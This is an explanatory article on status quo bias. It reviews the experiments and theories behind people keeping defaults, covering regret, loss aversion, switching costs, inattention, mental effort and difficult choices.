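# Why people stick with the status quo: regret, switching costs, difficult choices and the pull of what exists

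## What status quo bias is and how Anderson explains decision avoidance

Status quo bias is the tendency to keep the current state of affairs, or the default, more often than its merits and the costs of changing justify. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. The default is usually the status quo, since most things stay the same when nobody intervenes, but a fixed-price energy contract, for example, may roll over into a more expensive one if the customer does nothing. Researchers have found the bias in choices of investments, health insurance and consumer brands, but they still disagree about its causes. The main proposed causes are fear of later regret, the cost and effort of switching, the difficulty of choosing, and a tendency to assume that whatever exists is good.

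### The 1988 experiments

The economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser named the bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. In one, the student inherits a large sum of money from a great-uncle. The neutral version offers four ways to invest it: shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. In the other version, the student inherits a portfolio with a significant portion already in one of those four investments, and decides whether to leave it alone or move the money. Students were told that taxes and broker's commission on any change would be insignificant. Each of the four investments was the existing one for some students, and no student saw more than one version.

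In the neutral version 32% chose municipal bonds. When the great-uncle's money was already in municipal bonds, 47% chose them, and when it was in something else, 21% did. The other investments show the same advantage for the one already held:

| Investment | Chosen when already held | Chosen in the neutral version | Chosen when something else was held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk shares | 39% | 32% | 29% |
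| High-risk shares | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

The groups were small (the 47% is 9 students out of 19), and the gap between "already held" and "something else held" is statistically significant only for municipal bonds. The evidence for the bias comes more from the pattern across all the problems, which also covered budgets, job offers and car colours. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the problems and fitted two lines. If a share *n* of people pick an option in the neutral version, roughly 0.17 + 0.83*n* pick it when it is the status quo, and 0.83*n* when something else is.

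So if two options would otherwise split people evenly, making one of them the status quo shifts the split to about 59 to 41. The boost is larger for less popular options. By the same formula, an option with 10% support rises to about 25%, while one with 80% support gains only about three points. In other words, people with a strong preference mostly follow it.

Another problem measured the attachment in money. Students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older office building and a newer, better-placed one, with the new landlord covering the moving expenses. Students who started in the old building would pay extra rent for the new one, on average about 10% of the new rent. Students who started in the new building wanted a rent cut of about 22% to move to the old one. The buildings were the same in both versions, so without bias the two figures should have nearly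 matched.

All of these choices were hypothetical and unpaid, which is a fair reason for suspicion, but the basic result has held up reasonably well. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, a preregistered study, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) reran four of the problems with more than 600 Americans and found strong support for the bias in three.

### When staying put is a mistake

Keeping the same thing year after year is not by itself evidence of bias. People may like what they have, and switching takes money, time and effort. Switching is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose a household could save $100 by changing its electricity tariff, but finding the new tariff and filling in the forms would take three hours. If the householder values an hour at $20, switching costs $60, and someone who stays gives up a net gain of $40. If the job took six hours, switching would cost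 $120 and staying would be the right decision. An observer who knows only that the household never switched can't tell which case applies.

Staying makes sense more often when the alternatives are uncertain. A family that returns to the same holiday town knows it is reliable, and might have several bad holidays before finding a better one. Thinking also takes time and effort, so someone who analysed a decision carefully once may sensibly keep to the result until circumstances change, even after forgetting the reasons.

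This makes data from ordinary life hard to interpret. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also compared Harvard employees who had recently joined a health plan with colleagues who had enrolled before 1980. Among people aged 32 to 41, 12% of the newcomers chose the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, against 33% of the old enrollees, and in a typical year fewer than 4% of employees changed plans. Newcomers are a sensible control group because they have no existing plan to keep. But old enrollees may have a doctor they want to keep, and they would have to read up on several other plans before switching. The comparison shows that people's plans lag behind what similar people would now choose, but not how much of that lag goes beyond what the real inconvenience of switching would explain.

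Laboratory studies can make switching almost effortless. Krieger and Felder (2013), in *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes?*, had people choose among five health insurance policies, with real payouts depending on the choice. One group had full coverage as its default, another had a policy that left them paying half of any medical bill, and a control group had no default. Leaving the default took one mouse click, yet people's first choices still leaned towards it. The effect disappeared over the following rounds as people gained practice.

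Even without switching costs, keeping the status quo may be rational, because a person may reason that whoever set up the current arrangement had grounds for it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser accepted that this could explain the answers to two of their problems, where the questionnaire gave students little other information.

### Four ways of avoiding a decision

In a 2003 review, *The psychology of doing nothing*, the psychologist Christopher Anderson identified status quo bias as one of four forms of decision avoidance, along with omission bias, choice deferral and inaction inertia. He used "decision avoidance" to cover postponing a choice, failing to act and accepting the status quo.

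The stock example of status quo bias is New Coke. Consumers preferred its taste in blind tests before its launch in 1985, but most of them kept buying the original, as Han, Quadflieg and Ludwig (2023) recount in *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret*.

Omission bias is a preference for inaction over action, whether or not inaction preserves the current state. In *The Psychology of Doing Nothing*, a public lecture on business decisions, Drummond (2015) describes a disease that kills 10 people in 10,000 and a vaccine that kills 5. Drummond expects people to resist the vaccine even though it is safer, because deaths that result from action seem worse to them than deaths that result from inaction.

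Omission bias and status quo bias are easy to confuse, because keeping things as they are usually requires no action. They differ in cases like the energy contract that rolls over, where the customer who does nothing ends up with a change. *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance* summarises three experiments in which the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron separated the two. People favoured inaction even when it would alter the status quo. When both options required an act, or neither did, people showed no consistent preference for the status quo. In the example of the great-uncle's portfolio, the student who keeps the investments also does nothing, so some of what looks like attachment to the status quo may be reluctance to act.

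Choice deferral means putting off a choice among the available options. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir studied it in *Choice under Conflict* (1992). They asked people to imagine that they were thinking of buying a CD player and passed a shop holding a one-day sale. When the shop offered a popular Sony at a very good price, 34% said they would wait and learn more. When it also offered a better, more expensive Aiwa at an equally good discount, 46% said they would wait. Anyone willing to buy the Sony alone should not have decided to wait because a second good offer was added. Only 24% waited when the alternative to the Sony was a plainly inferior Aiwa, so the presence of a second machine did not by itself explain the increase. People hesitated when each option was better in some respect and they had to decide which respect mattered more.

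Inaction inertia is turning down a good offer because a better one was missed earlier. A shopper who has missed a table at 15% off becomes less likely to buy it at 10% off, even though it is still cheaper than full price. Under Tykocinski and Pittman's definition in *The consequences of doing nothing* (1998), the declined offer still has positive value in an absolute sense, so declining it looks like an error. The term has little to do with everyday inertia, where people stay put because they have no motive to change, since the shopper may want a table quite badly.

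### Anderson's rational-emotional model

Anderson explains all four forms with what he calls a rational-emotional model. Its main components are a calculation of costs and benefits, anticipated regret (the regret a person expects to feel if the choice turns out badly) and selection difficulty (how hard it is to settle on one option). Other influences, such as negative emotions or uncertainty about one's own preferences, affect avoidance through these components.

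On cost and benefit alone, the electricity customer should switch, because the $100 gain exceeds the $60 of trouble. But the customer may also imagine the new supplier sending wrong bills all winter, and expect to feel foolish for having left a company that worked. There may also be thirty tariffs, some with a low standing charge and others with a low unit price, and no obvious best choice. Either problem could keep the customer from switching, despite the net gain of $40.

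Anderson lists reversibility, expected feedback and perceived responsibility among the contributors to anticipated regret. People anticipate less regret from a choice they can undo than from a permanent one. Feedback matters because regret involves a comparison with what might have been, which is hard to make if people never learn how the rejected option turned out. Samuelson and Zeckhauser similarly noted that, in their questionnaire, an investor who replaces the great-uncle's shares can later see what those shares would have earned, whereas in several of the other problems the result of the rejected option stays unknown. Avoiding a decision also often lets people shift responsibility for a bad outcome onto a norm, an earlier decision or another person, and Han and colleagues treat this as the main reason why avoidance might spare people regret.

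Sources of selection difficulty include hard trade-offs, a small difference in attractiveness between the options, the number of options and limits on time. The CD players fit hard trade-offs well, but the role of the number of options is less clear. In the 1988 experiments, the status quo had a larger *relative* advantage when there were more alternatives, but difficulty isn't needed to explain this. The same two lines fitted the data for two, three and four options. With more options, each one starts with a smaller share, and options with small shares gain most from being the status quo.

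Time limits are also ambiguous because they can affect two of Anderson's components at once, possibly in opposite directions. Berens and Funke (2020), in *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*, note that earlier studies disagree on whether time pressure makes choosing harder or easier. A deadline also makes waiting riskier, because the options may vanish.

The model also includes two consequences of avoidance. One is experienced regret, the regret people actually feel afterwards, which may be smaller or larger than the regret they were trying to escape. The other is the regulation of fear, since setting a frightening decision aside brings some relief. Drummond calls this temporary psychological shelter, and describes a market trader who took another fifteen months to give notice after realising that she would have to dip into her savings to keep her stall going.

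Anderson combined separate lines of research, each with its own tasks and preferred explanation, into one model and proposed that they share causes. Studies supported many of the model's individual links, but mostly one at a time. Evidence that regret matters for inaction inertia and difficulty for choice deferral does not establish that both work together in a single decision. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020) still wrote in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* that researchers had often studied these effects in isolation.

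Anderson counted both postponing a choice and rejecting every option as choice deferral, but Berens and Funke found that the two depended mainly on different conditions. They gave 312 people eight everyday student dilemmas and varied several conditions together. Postponing depended mainly on time pressure, and also on selection difficulty and how indecisive the person was, while rejecting everything depended mainly on how unattractive the options were. Turning down two bad flats is therefore different from delaying a choice between two good ones, and it may not be a failing.

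### Loss aversion as a rival explanation

The best-known competing explanation is loss aversion, which doesn't depend on regret or difficulty. Loss aversion, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. It produces status quo bias because people take their present position as the reference point, so they count whatever they would give up by switching as a loss and whatever they would get as a gain.

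Suppose a new job pays $3,000 more a year but adds commuting time that the worker values at $2,000. Moving would leave the worker $1,000 a year better off. But if losses count double, the worker weighs a gain of $3,000 against a loss of $4,000 and stays. If the same worker had started in the better-paid job, leaving it would mean a gain of $2,000 against a loss of $6,000, so the worker would stay there too.

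Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought that loss aversion explained part of their results. They described the bias as "consistent with, but not solely prompted by, loss aversion", because it also appeared in problems such as the choice of a car's colour, where the wording didn't present the options as gains or losses. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, since someone told that a silver car is on order may feel that taking the red one means giving up the silver. Anderson lists the degree of loss aversion among the factors that contribute to anticipated regret. In his view, it is one reason people expect to regret a change, whereas on the rival account, giving losses more weight than gains is enough to keep people from changing, even if they never think about regret.

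## How anticipated regret favours staying put

The regret explanation of status quo bias assumes that people anticipate how they will feel if a choice turns out badly. When a change turns out badly, the person who made it can easily imagine having left things alone, and the result feels like their own fault. When staying put turns out badly, the better alternative is harder to picture, and some of the blame can fall on whoever set things up. The same loss should therefore hurt more after a change, which gives people who foresee this a reason to stay even when changing is the better bet.

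This argument claims that people regret a bad outcome more after making a change than after staying put, and that anticipating this regret keeps them from changing. Researchers have tested the first claim far more often than the second.

### Norm theory and the two investors

The first half draws on norm theory, which the psychologists Kahneman and Miller published in 1986. They proposed that people judge an event against the alternatives it brings to mind. People readily imagine something routine in place of something exceptional, but seldom the other way round. So when a bad result has an unusual cause, people can easily imagine a better one, and they react more emotionally.

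In one test, Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a man who died in a car crash on his way home, and asked people to complete his family's "if only" thoughts. Some people read that he had taken an unusual route at his regular time, others that he had left unusually early and taken his regular route. Of the answers that mentioned either route or time, more than 80% changed the unusual feature back to normal. In another story, a driver who almost never gives lifts and one who often does each pick up a hitch-hiker and are robbed. Most people (88%) expected the first driver to feel more regret, although 77% thought that others would criticise the second more severely, so expected regret does not just reflect other people's blame.

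The story closest to status quo bias is about two investors. Mr Paul owns shares in company A, considers switching to company B and decides against it. Mr George owns shares in company B and switches to company A. Both then learn that they would have been $1,200 better off with company B. They own the same shares and missed out on the same amount, yet 92% of 138 people said that George felt more regret. Kahneman and Miller explain that people usually find it easier to imagine not doing something they did than doing something they didn't do.

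Later studies support the general pattern. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports two preregistered studies, with 684 participants, that replicated three of the classic experiments on routine and exceptional behaviour. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, found a weaker result with a variant of the investors' story. They told 62 students about two investors who each made 6,000 shekels and missed out on another 4,000. About 68% thought that the one who had kept his shares felt better, and the figure was the same when both investors had lost money.

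These answers are guesses about fictional people, so they are weak evidence of how regret feels but better evidence of how people expect it to feel. The explanation of status quo bias depends only on that expectation.

### When regret outweighs a good bet

The asymmetry could stop someone from making a worthwhile change. As an invented example, suppose switching has a 0.6 probability of turning out 10 units better than staying and a 0.4 probability of turning out 10 units worse. On average, switching gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units.

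Now suppose that each missed unit brings 1 unit of regret after a wrong switch, but only 0.2 after wrongly staying. The expected regret from switching is 0.4 × 10 × 1 = 4, and from staying it is 0.6 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.2. Relative to staying, switching scores

2 − 4 + 1.2 = −0.8

and the person stays. If regret weighed 0.5 per unit in both cases, the score would be 2 − 2 + 3 = +3, and the person would switch.

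With equal weights, regret makes switching *more* attractive than the expected gain alone, because staying is more likely to be the mistake. A general fear of regret therefore doesn't explain status quo bias. People have to regret wrongly switching more than wrongly staying, and in this example more than four times as much (above 0.8 per unit, against 0.2), for the person to stay. If the two options had equal chances of winning, any difference would be enough, so regret should matter most when the choice is close.

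The calculation also leaves out pleasure. If unusual causes strengthen emotions in general, a successful switch should feel especially good. If pleasure gets the same weights as regret, 1 per unit after a correct switch and 0.2 after correctly staying, the score for switching rises from −0.8 to +4.4. So the explanation works only if people care more about anticipated regret than anticipated pleasure. The students' answers in Baron and Ritov offer some support for this. When the investors got the better outcome, 55% to 58% of the students thought the one who had switched felt better, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

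### Avoiding change or avoiding action

George both acted and changed his holding, while Paul did neither, so either the action or the change could explain George's greater regret. Ritov and Baron, in *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992), separated the two with scenarios in which things change unless somebody acts. For example, George's broker might be going to move his money to company A on Friday unless he phones to object. If he phones and company A then does better, he has acted to keep what he had.

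In scenarios of this kind, people reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that followed an action, whether the action changed the existing state or preserved it. This fits their preference for inaction even when inaction would bring about a change. If action alone causes the extra regret, fear of regret favours keeping an existing arrangement only when that takes no action. A customer whose energy contract is about to roll over into a more expensive one would feel safer letting it happen.

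Reluctance to act is only part of the reason people stick with the status quo. Experiments by Schweitzer, which Baron and Ritov discuss, found a preference for the status quo even when both options required action. Baron and Ritov's own 1994 experiments also found a bias towards the status quo that was independent of the bias towards inaction.

Expected regret also depends on what people regard as normal. Han and colleagues describe scenarios in which Feldman and Albarracín varied whether acting or not acting was the norm. Readers expected more regret from the person who acted when inaction was normal, but this difference shrank or even reversed when action was normal. Norm theory can accommodate this because it holds that an action hurts more only if it departs from what people expect.

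### Missed offers

Anticipated regret plays a slightly different role in inaction inertia, the tendency to turn down a good offer after missing a better one. If the table in the earlier example normally costs $1,000 and the shopper missed it at $850, buying it now for $900 would save $100 but would also remind them of the $50 they lost by not acting sooner. Tykocinski and Pittman proposed that people keep declining to avoid this regret, since walking away lets them stop thinking about the missed offer.

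The simpler explanations are that $900 may look like poor value after $850, and that a shop that has held one sale may hold another. The regret account makes a different prediction when the shopper can't avoid reminders of the missed sale. Suppose a friend bought the same table for $850 and the shopper sees it every week. Declining would no longer spare the shopper much regret, so they should be more willing to buy. If the problem were only that $900 looks expensive, seeing the friend's table should not make them more willing, and might make the price look even worse.

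It is also unclear whether declining reduces regret. Han and colleagues found only three measurements that bear on this, from two papers, and all three pointed towards more regret among people who declined. That doesn't refute the regret account, since people can be wrong about what will spare them regret.

### Regret in the brain scanner

Two imaging studies looked for a link between regret and staying put. The task in the 2010 study by Fleming, Thomas and Dolan gave no feedback on outcomes, but Nicolle and colleagues (2011), in *A regret-induced status quo bias*, told people after each decision whether they had been right. According to NEJM Clinician, 17 young adults watched a virtual tennis court, judged whether each ball was in or out, and earned money for correct answers. They answered by pressing one of two keys and kept a finger on that key until the next ball. This made the previous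 answer the status quo, and people kept it more often than they changed it.

Participants felt more regret when they made a mistake by rejecting the status quo than when they made one by accepting it. Mistaken rejections also produced a stronger signal in the anterior insula, deep in the side of the brain, and in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. A similar pattern of activity predicted that the person would accept the status quo on the next ball. The status quo was the previous answer, so accepting it meant repeating an answer that had just been wrong, though about a different ball. People therefore seem to have been avoiding switching itself rather than the answer that had failed.

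This is some of the most direct evidence that regret contributes to status quo bias, but it comes from 17 people and is correlational. A mistaken switch might also make people less confident in their judgement, which could lead them to stay whether or not they felt regret. The regret was also about the last ball, and the study did not measure how much regret people expected from the next one.

Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Insula and Striatum Mediate the Default Bias*, used a gambling task in which one card was the default. People chose the default card more often than the alternative and reacted more emotionally to outcomes after switching. A greater tendency to switch was associated with less activity during the decision in the anterior insula, which also responded when people switched and lost. Choosing the default activated the ventral striatum, which responds to rewards. This suggests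 that keeping the default may also be mildly pleasant in itself.

Activity in the insula isn't enough to show that an emotion is regret. *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression*, a 2013 review, describes a study in which both regret and disappointment activated the anterior insula. Kwon et al. (2026) combined brain scans from 540 people and found that the upper part of the anterior insula responds to pain, other unpleasant experiences, pleasant experiences and tasks that require mental control. In the tennis study, the evidence for regret comes mainly from what participants reported feeling, and the scans add a link between one decision and the next.

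### Do people who stay regret less?

Han and colleagues pooled 59 effects from 13 papers that compared regret after avoiding a decision with regret after not avoiding it. They expressed each difference as a standardised effect size, *g*, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. A negative *g* means that people who avoided the decision felt less regret.

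| Comparison | Effect on regret (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All forms of avoidance together | −0.23 | −0.48 to 0.01 |
| Keeping the status quo | −0.45 | −0.74 to −0.17 |
| Not acting | 0.11 | −0.22 to 0.43 |
| Keeping the status quo after it had previously gone badly | 1.40 | 0.81 to 1.98 |

The overall effect was not statistically significant. Keeping the status quo reduced regret by a little under half a standard deviation across 33 effects, but inaction had no reliable effect. This is hard to reconcile with the 1992 scenarios, in which action itself seemed to cause the regret. Part of the difficulty is deciding how to classify cases. If someone does nothing, the situation changes and the person regrets it, a researcher can record either that inaction increased regret or that departing from the status quo did.

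The difference between the forms of avoidance is also evidence against the idea that having something else to blame is enough to reduce regret, because people who fail to act should then feel less regret too. Han and colleagues suggest that people who stick with the status quo may also have compared the options less closely, which would leave them with fewer vivid alternatives to regret.

Published studies may exaggerate the overall effect, since the results showed signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to leave weak or null results unpublished. The evidence of bias was weaker for the status quo studies alone. Six further papers on the status quo, which the analysis could not include in its calculations, all at least partly supported the same conclusion.

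Han and colleagues included only studies that measured regret after a choice. Someone may keep an insurance policy out of habit and later feel little regret. The low regret would then be a result of staying, not the reason for it. The meta-analysis supports the premise that people regret changing more than staying, but it doesn't test whether they stay because they anticipate that regret.

### When regret pushes people to change

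The pattern reverses in the last row of the table. When the same choice had already gone badly, people who kept the status quo felt much *more* regret than people who changed. This figure rests on only four effects, but the reasoning is familiar. Someone who returns to a garage that botched their last repair, and gets another bad one, will think they should have known better. In norm theory's terms, repeating a failed choice is abnormal, so keeping the status quo no longer protects people from regret.

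Regret can even drive people away from a good decision. In *Once bitten, twice shy*, Marcatto, Cosulich and Ferrante (2015) had students play a rigged game of blackjack, in which the aim is to get as close to 21 as possible without going over. Every player reached 18, and most stopped there. The dealer then won with 19. Some of those who had stopped learned that the next card would have been a 2, so they would have won with 20. Others learned that it would have been an 8, so they would have lost either way. Both groups had made the same good decision and lost, but only the first had much to regret.

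When the players reached 18 again in the second round, 44% of the first group took another card, compared with 24% of the second group. Players who had reported more regret were more likely to switch.

A second experiment tested whether the earlier regret influenced choices by making people anticipate more regret. After the blackjack round, students turned over cards for money, knowing that one card in ten would wipe out their winnings. They could stop at any time and would not find out where the bad card was, so they could avoid regret by stopping early. If regret at blackjack had made students more wary of future regret, they should have stopped sooner. Instead, students who had regretted stopping at blackjack turned over about seven cards on average, compared with about six for the others. Marcatto and colleagues concluded that experienced regret directly discourages people from repeating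 the decision that caused it.

The same rule can account for the tennis result, where the regretted decision was often a switch, so regret led people to stay. At blackjack, players regretted stopping, and regret led them to take a card. If people simply do less of whatever they last regretted, they will show status quo bias wherever changing causes more regret than staying, without having to forecast regret. The rule has exceptions. In *A Role for the Striatum in Regret-related Choice Repetition*, Nicolle, Bach and colleagues (2011) found that people placing repeated bets tended at first to repeat choices they had reason to regret, perhaps to make up for them, as gamblers do when they chase losses.

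### Does anticipated regret affect choices?

There is reasonable evidence that people take future regret into account, though much of it comes from choices between gambles. In *Regret and its avoidance* (2005), Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people as they repeatedly chose between two gambles. Sometimes participants saw only the result of the gamble they chose, and sometimes they saw both results, so they could learn that the other gamble would have paid more. When they knew they would see both, they favoured gambles with less potential for regret, even after accounting for expected winnings. They also became more averse to regret as the experiment went on. Some of the brain activity that accompanied regret reappeared just before they chose.

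In *A causal role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in regulating anticipated regret*, Ai, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a weak electrical current to 30 students with high anxiety, intended to reduce activity in the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex. Another 31 received a sham treatment. The real stimulation reduced risk-taking and changed how strongly anticipated regret influenced choices between gambles.

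The study inferred anticipated regret from people's choices, using a formula that compares the worst result of each gamble with the best result of the other. Suppose gamble A pays 10 or loses 5, and gamble B pays 20 or loses 20. Choosing A risks ending up 25 behind B, while choosing B risks ending up 30 behind A, so someone who wants to minimise regret should pick A. But the formula ignores how likely each result is, so a person who gives too little weight to probabilities would look regret-averse by this measure even without thinking about regret.

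The two experiments make it plausible that anticipated regret can influence a decision, but neither gave people a status quo to keep. Anticipated regret would favour staying if people expect to regret a bad change more than a bad decision to stay.

People may also expect more regret than they will feel. Bjälkebring, Västfjäll and colleagues (2016), in *Regulation of Experienced and Anticipated Regret in Daily Decision Making*, had 108 people keep an online diary for eight days. Participants regretted 30% of the decisions they had made but expected to regret 70% of their upcoming decisions. The two figures refer to different decisions, and participants also reported taking steps to prevent regret, so expecting regret may have helped them avoid some of it. But if part of the gap exists because people predict regret poorly, some are giving up worthwhile changes to avoid regret that would have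 been milder than they feared or wouldn't have occurred at all.

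## Switching costs, mental effort and difficult choices

People can also keep a poor arrangement for reasons other than fear of regret. The electricity customer may think that switching is too much trouble, or may never have looked at another tariff. Most attempts to estimate the monetary cost of this inertia use health insurance records, because plans and premiums change every year and people who do nothing usually keep the plan they have.

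### What staying costs

In LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), the economist Benjamin Handel describes comparing two groups of about 1,500 new employees at one firm who were almost identical demographically. One group joined in the year that premiums for comprehensive health insurance rose, and chose a plan at the new prices. The other had joined a year earlier, and many of them already had comprehensive insurance as their default. The later group was much less likely to choose it. After allowing for people's health and dislike of risk, Handel estimated in work published in 2013 that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year.

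If an hour is worth $20, a switching cost of about $2,000 would pay for about 100 hours of comparing plans and filling in forms. Few people need that long, so the time involved can't be the whole explanation. Other estimates are also large. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* puts the cost of inertia on California's insurance exchange at 44% of the average premium. Economists infer such figures from behaviour by working out how costly switching would have to be for people's choices to make sense, so the figures measure how strongly people stick to their plans but don't explain why.

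### Not looking and not bothering

In Medicare Part D, the US government's prescription drug insurance programme, only about 10% of people switch plans each year, and the choices of those who stay get worse on average, according to an earlier version of a study of the programme. The 10% figure could mean that only one person in ten looks at the alternatives and all of them switch, or that everybody looks and nine in ten decide the saving isn't worth the trouble. A simpler form would help in the second case but would do nothing for people who never look.

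*Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D* (Heiss, McFadden and colleagues, 2021) separated these explanations with a model in which only people who pay attention go on to choose. The two can in principle be distinguished because someone who isn't looking can't respond to a rival plan's price cut, however large, while someone put off by the trouble of switching will switch once the saving is big enough. Heiss and colleagues found that inattention was an important source of inertia. Switching costs also mattered, particularly for people who were less able or less willing to choose carefully.

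*Sources of inertia in the individual health insurance market* went further, using enrolment records from California to separate inattention and hassle from the wish to keep the same doctors. Inattention and hassle accounted for nearly all the inertia. Loyalty to doctors is therefore less likely to explain most of the inertia in comparisons like the one at Harvard, although that was a different market and period. The exact split depends on the model's assumptions about attention, which insurance records don't measure directly.

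### Staying for lack of a reason to move

Someone who never looks at other plans has no motive to change. The marketing researcher David Gal argued in *A Psychological Law of Inertia and the Illusion of Loss Aversion* (2006) that people who do look can also lack a motive, if they have no clear preference between their current option and another. One of Gal's examples is a person who owns a quarter minted in Denver and is offered one minted in Philadelphia in exchange. Most people would keep their own coin, but it is hard to believe that parting with it would hurt.

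Gal's account can also explain why people ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which is the standard evidence for loss aversion. Suppose someone can only say that a mug is worth between $4 and $6 to them. They have a clear reason to buy it below $4 and to sell it above $6, but no clear reason to do either in between. Their buying and selling prices therefore differ by $2, even though they weigh losses and gains equally. The two prices that students put on the better office building in the 1988 experiments could differ for the same reason.

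Inertia explains why people pass up small or unclear advantages better than why they pass up large ones. An employee who knew that another plan would save $2,032 would have a motive to switch, so staying suggests that many people don't know, or that something else holds them back. Inertia also doesn't easily explain Schweitzer's finding that people prefer the status quo even when both options require action. If they have to act anyway, the lack of a motive to act should no longer favour what they have. Unless researchers measure motives separately, the explanation risks being circular, because they could take any failure to switch as proof that the motive was too weak.

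### Do people avoid mental effort?

An unpleasant task may deter people more than the time it takes would suggest. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) tested whether people avoid mental effort for its own sake. In the first of six experiments, 43 people chose repeatedly between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a coloured number. If it was blue, they said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time in one deck and 10% of the time in the other, so people using the second deck had to change tasks on most cards. They chose the easier deck 68% of the time.

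The participants believed that the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they weren't choosing the easier deck to finish sooner. They weren't just avoiding mistakes, because the 14 people who made more mistakes with the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people who said they hadn't noticed any difference in how often the decks changed colour chose the easier deck 71% of the time, so people may avoid effort without realising it.

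Both decks involved work, but someone who keeps the status quo often does nothing. Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht (2022), in *Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?*, ran 12 studies with 1,274 people in which the alternative to a mental task was doing nothing. In the first, people could either add three to each of four digits or look at a white screen with the words "do nothing" for ten seconds. They chose the arithmetic about 60% of the time. In a pilot study where the alternative was to add one to each digit, people chose to add three only 39% of the time. Across the 12 studies, Wu and colleagues found little evidence that people avoided effort when the alternative was doing nothing, which participants usually found more boring.

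Effort may well keep people from switching when they have something better to do. A householder who ignores a letter about tariffs, for example, can watch television instead of staring at a blank screen. But the studies show that people don't simply pick whatever takes the least effort, so ease alone isn't enough to explain why they keep the status quo.

Effort also doesn't explain why some people deliberate for a long time and then keep what they have. In *Choosing to avoid*, Luce (1998) studied distressing trade-offs, such as how much safety to give up in a car in return for other benefits. The more negative emotion people felt, the more often they chose an option that let them avoid the trade-off, such as keeping the status quo. These avoidant choices went with longer response times, whereas people trying to save effort should have chosen quickly. In one of the two experiments, people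 who chose an avoidant option also reported less negative emotion afterwards, which fits Anderson's idea that avoidance helps to regulate fear. Effort could still play a role, since people may have worked at the problem, got stuck and given up.

Other people accept a default with little thought. Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues (2020), in *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults*, looked for signs of this in people's later choices. In one experiment, about 2,500 Americans chose a hotel in Toronto and another in Montreal for an imaginary trip. People who have just seen a four-star hotel priced far above a three-star one usually find a moderate price difference in the next city more acceptable. The researchers reasoned that this contrast requires some thought about the first choice, so it should be weaker among people who simply accepted a default. Three experiments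 and a field study with a car manufacturer supported the prediction. Passive acceptance and long deliberation can therefore both end in the default, though probably in different circumstances, since few people agonise over a hotel on an imaginary trip as they might over the safety of a car.

A choice with many options is not necessarily a difficult one. In Medicare Part D, *Paying Attention or Paying Too Much in Medicare Part D* (2015) found no evidence that a longer list of plans made people more likely to keep their current plan. Additional plans made them more likely to switch, unless the new plans were relatively expensive. A longer list takes more work to read, but it may also include a plan that is clearly better than the current one. People seem to be held back by options that are closely matched, as with the two CD players.

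### Difficult calls on a virtual tennis court

Fleming, Thomas and Dolan varied the difficulty of a decision in *Overcoming status quo bias in the human brain* (2010). Their task resembled the one that Nicolle and colleagues later used. Participants in a brain scanner judged whether tennis balls had landed in or out, keeping a finger on the same key to accept the default and switching keys to reject it. The 16 people in the analysis were right on 95.1% of easy trials and 58.0% of hard ones, where guessing would give 50%.

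Participants favoured the default only on hard trials, where they made more mistakes when they accepted it than when they rejected it. They got no feedback, so they could not have been reacting to regret over a mistake they had just discovered, as people in the later study may have been.

Signal detection theory suggests that difficulty may not have made people more attached to the default. The theory describes a decision with two numbers, sensitivity and the criterion. In this task, sensitivity is how well a person can tell a wrong default from a right one, and the criterion is how much evidence against the default the person needs before rejecting it. For an unbiased person whose default is right half the time, sensitivity is 2*z*(accuracy), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. This gives about 2 × 1.65 = 3.3 for the easy balls and 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 for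 the hard ones.

Now suppose that the person moves the criterion by *c* towards accepting the default. With sensitivity *d*, the proportion of defaults accepted is

½[Φ(*c* + *d*/2) + Φ(*c* − *d*/2)]

where Φ is the share of the normal curve below a given value. The first term covers defaults that are right and the second those that are wrong. Moving the criterion by 0.2 has these effects:

| | Easy balls | Hard balls |
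|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Defaults accepted without bias | 50% | 50% |
| Defaults accepted after the shift | 52% | 58% |
| Correct calls without bias | 95.1% | 58.0% |
| Correct calls after the shift | 94.8% | 57.8% |

The same shift raises default acceptance by about 2 percentage points on easy trials and 8 on hard ones, because more balls fall close to the criterion on hard trials. So an increase in acceptance doesn't by itself show that people became more reluctant to reject the default. The shift reduces accuracy very little, because on hard trials it mainly replaces wrong rejections with wrong acceptances.

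Fleming and colleagues found that the criterion shifted only on hard trials, which rules out an equal shift on easy and hard trials but not a small, constant reluctance to switch keys. If someone rejects the default only when at least 52% sure that it is wrong, their criterion shifts by 0.2 on hard trials. On easy trials the evidence is so much clearer that the same rule shifts the criterion by only about 0.02. That would raise default acceptance by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little for a study of 16 people to detect. Difficulty may therefore matter because a slight preference for the default changes more choices when the evidence is weak, even if the preference is no stronger.

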